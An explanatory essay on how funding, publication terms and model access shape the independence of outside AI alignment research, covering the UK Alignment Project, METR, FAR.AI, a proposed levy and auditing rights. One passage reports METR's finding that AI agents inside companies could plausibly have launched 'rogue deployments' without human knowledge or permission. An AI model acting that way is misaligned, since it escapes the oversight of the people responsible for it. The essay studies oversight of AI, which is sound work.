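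Benton wants companies to report safety incidents and near misses under stricter rules. Reports of near misses are especially informative because a near miss usually has no outside victim who could reveal it. Quarterly figures on the computing each safety team received would have settled most of the argument over OpenAI's 20 percent. If a company's staff and an outside group ran the same tests on the same models, researchers could compare their results much as Lundh and colleagues compared drug trials.

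A register would still miss studies that nobody proposed, because researchers who expect a refusal may choose a safer question. Anonymous surveys of current and former staff could help measure how often this happens, although people who talked themselves out of a question, as Bengio did for years, might not remember doing so.

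## Whether outside and pooled funding restores independence

Better records would show how often AI companies withhold findings, but the researchers would still work for the companies. Another remedy is to fund alignment research outside these companies, sometimes with their money. Europe's climate sensors are a partial precedent because they fly on weather satellites but have a separate budget.

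Outside and pooled funding protects some of the four parts of independence better than others. It helps researchers most in choosing their own questions, and a fund with several backers can survive the loss of one. Access improves least, because AI companies still decide who may study an unreleased model. The table compares the Alignment Project, a British government fund, with two American nonprofits, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and FAR.AI, which does technical safety research.

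| | Alignment Project | METR | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the projects | A selection board, from researchers' proposals | METR | FAR.AI, if funders agree to pay |
| Who controls access to unreleased models | AI companies | AI companies | AI companies |
| Who controls publication | Depends on each project's funder | METR, except for companies' confidential information | FAR.AI, subject to any agreements with funders and companies |
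| Who can end the money | Each funder | Donors, which do not include AI companies | Each funder, including a fund that AI companies support |

### How the Alignment Project chooses research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new backers raised the total to £27 million, about a fifth of it (£5.6 million) from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, along with foundations, investors and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

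The companies' combined share is probably well over a fifth. At the launch, the UK government said AWS would offer up to £5 million in computing credits. If those credits count towards the £27 million, OpenAI and AWS together supplied up to 39 percent of it.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Each applicant first described a problem and a plan for solving it in up to 500 words. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told reviewers to judge whether the work was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. Reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals.

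An AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, then spent several weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications, in case they favoured projects they had helped to shape. A selection board made the final decisions and funded 60 projects, at most 7.5 percent of applications, with an average of about £450,000 each.

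Government researchers therefore have considerable influence over the questions, since they set the priorities and help redraft the proposals. They do not sell AI models, so they have less reason than a company to avoid an unwelcome answer. But the government wants people to use AI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* calls trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and presents alignment research as a way to overcome it.

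Conflicts of interest can also arise when no company is involved. One of the first grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is one of the fund's expert advisers. The advisers guide the fund's research focus, while the panel and board assess applications. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage. In such a small field, it could hardly find expert advisers with no ties to any applicant.

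### OpenAI's reason for paying

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that companies have no advantage in many kinds of research that do not need frontier models or much computing power. It says the field will need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from outside if today's main methods fail on more capable systems.

Suppose two teams each have a 30 percent chance of solving a problem. If they share an assumption and so succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 30 percent. If their results are independent, it is 51 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). OpenAI would lose this benefit if it picked outside projects that resembled its own, so it has a selfish reason to let someone else choose.

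The first grants look different from most company research. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems, and researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. But OpenAI can still welcome research that is uncorrelated with its own. It has much less reason to pay for a study that might show its latest product is unsafe.

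OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that reviewers have already approved. This is believable for the first round, because researchers had written their proposals and experts had reviewed them before OpenAI made its grant. At the average grant size, OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects, so the other 48 or so could have gone ahead without it.

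The fund's rules allow a funder more influence than OpenAI says it has. AISI's guidance, written before OpenAI joined, lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. In a later round, a company could use that right to avoid paying for projects it finds awkward. Another funder could still pay for them, which is one advantage of a pool.

### What the grant terms allow

AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and its funder. It advised them to check the funder's requirements before releasing results, and warned that projects backed by venture capital might face additional commercial restrictions.

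The terms are clearest for projects that the government pays for itself. Under DSIT's model agreement, researchers own what they produce, may spend grant money on publishing it, and need approval only for papers that contain the government's confidential information. They may not spend the money on lobbying. Other funders can set different terms, so a researcher whose grant comes from a company may not have the same protections.

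The same agreement gives researchers much less security about their questions and their money. The government can change a project's scope or budget with reasonable written notice, but the researchers may not change the project. Either side can end the grant on 30 working days' notice without giving a reason. The government can also end it if an employee of the recipient brings the department into disrepute, a vague condition that might worry someone with an embarrassing result.

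The fund may not last. When AISI announced the first 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Nothing suggests a company caused the change. But AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so many grantees will soon need another source of money.

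### Evaluators that refuse company money

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from people who work at the leading ones. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individuals. Companies do give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research. Refusing their money makes hiring harder because, as Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains, the group has to compete with AI companies for staff.

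A pilot study in early 2026 tested how much freedom this gives. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments hard to stop.

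The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. But each company could remove confidential information about itself, and METR reported a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the study without METR telling the public.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected these terms and some of its judgments. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to its assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does, which seems right as long as testing is voluntary. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the companies' industry body, the Frontier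 Model Forum, describes outside assessment as something its members do "where appropriate".

METR can still publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic gave it confidential material to review a report in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A company that paid for such a review might get the same answer, but readers would have more reason to doubt a favourable one.

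Secrecy also limits scrutiny inside METR. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer colleagues can check the work.

### Nonprofits with several funders

FAR.AI has several backers and says that varied funding helps it stay independent and survive changes in what funders want. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments made during 2025 and names five main supporters. One is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports, so some of the money may come indirectly from AI companies. FAR.AI planned to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30.

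How well this works depends on the size of each contribution, which the announcement does not give. If five funders each paid $6 million, FAR.AI could lose one and keep 80 percent of its money. If one paid $24 million and the others $1.5 million each, losing the largest would leave it with 20 percent. Funders who share beliefs about AI may also change their minds together, and then having five helps much less.

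### Charitable money from AI company shares

Philanthropic money may itself come from AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many of its employees have promised shares to charity.

Some members of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to give where they can do the most good, fear that this money will weaken oversight of Anthropic. Donors who have worked at Anthropic, own its shares and take advice from the same people may prefer research that helps the company develop AI safely over groups that want it to stop. Nonprofits that need the money may avoid conclusions these donors would dislike, even if no donor threatens them.

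Others reply that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another and that some may support its critics. Governments and foundations with no stake in AI companies have also begun to pay for more of this research. One employee who pledged half of their shares argued that the pledge added little bias, because colleagues' much larger holdings would go to similar causes anyway. That argument may be right about one person's motives, but it supports the critics' main point that the donors tend to want the same things.

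The critics suggest testing their fear against two predictions, that Anthropic shares will supply more than 40 percent of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years and that groups calling for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. Slower growth alone would be weak evidence, because donors might doubt that those groups' plans would work.

METR's ban on donations from company employees is a partial defence. As worded on its website, the ban does not mention former employees who still own shares, and it does not clearly cover employees who give to a general fund that later chooses to support METR. A stricter rule would close these gaps, but it would cost METR money and require METR to trace the source of its donors' wealth.

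### A levy on AI companies

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading companies pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on AI into a shared fund. At 2025 spending levels, each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. If the four companies in METR's pilot paid this every year, they would raise $40 million to $200 million annually, compared with about $36 million in the Alignment Project's whole fund.

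The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company could reward a lenient one. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. The plan protects the choice of assessor well, but Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, and companies that join voluntarily can stop paying.

A legislature could make the payments compulsory and give the money to a public body. Companies could no longer withdraw when they disliked a result, but politicians could still redirect the money, as NASA's managers did with part of NEO Surveyor's budget, so the law would have to reserve it for research. A levy on AI investment would also shrink if companies invested less, even if they did so because the research had shown their systems were dangerous.

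### A legal right of access

Funding does not help researchers who cannot study the system that worries them. Even people testing a released model can lose their accounts, because good-faith safety research may break a company's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* discusses a "safe harbor", a promise that a company will not punish such research. A safe harbor would place little burden on companies, although criminals might pose as researchers. It would protect outsiders' existing access to released models but give them no access to unreleased ones.

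A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, suggested a stronger rule under which at least one person at METR must have access to a model once ten people at the company can use it. Companies could adopt this through a public agreement, or a government could require it. The commenter also described how hard it had been to keep a model available to METR while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems. Providing access takes engineers' time, and each additional user creates another possible way for the model to be stolen.

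Some campaigners want governments to require outside testing. Secure AI Now cites METR's pilot in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* and urges Congress to pass such a requirement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They note that developers can now strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Several of the group work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits.

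They want auditors to see inside models, interview staff and check how a company divides its computing power. An auditor with those rights could have checked whether OpenAI's superalignment team received the fifth of computing power it was promised. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

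Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would reduce the temptation to please a future employer or protect a former one, but they would also temporarily keep some of the people who know the companies' systems best out of auditing. Joe Benton, for example, went straight from Anthropic's safety team to METR.

Even with a legal right of access, auditors could struggle to tell whether a company had shown them everything. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the methods needed for the top two levels do not exist yet.
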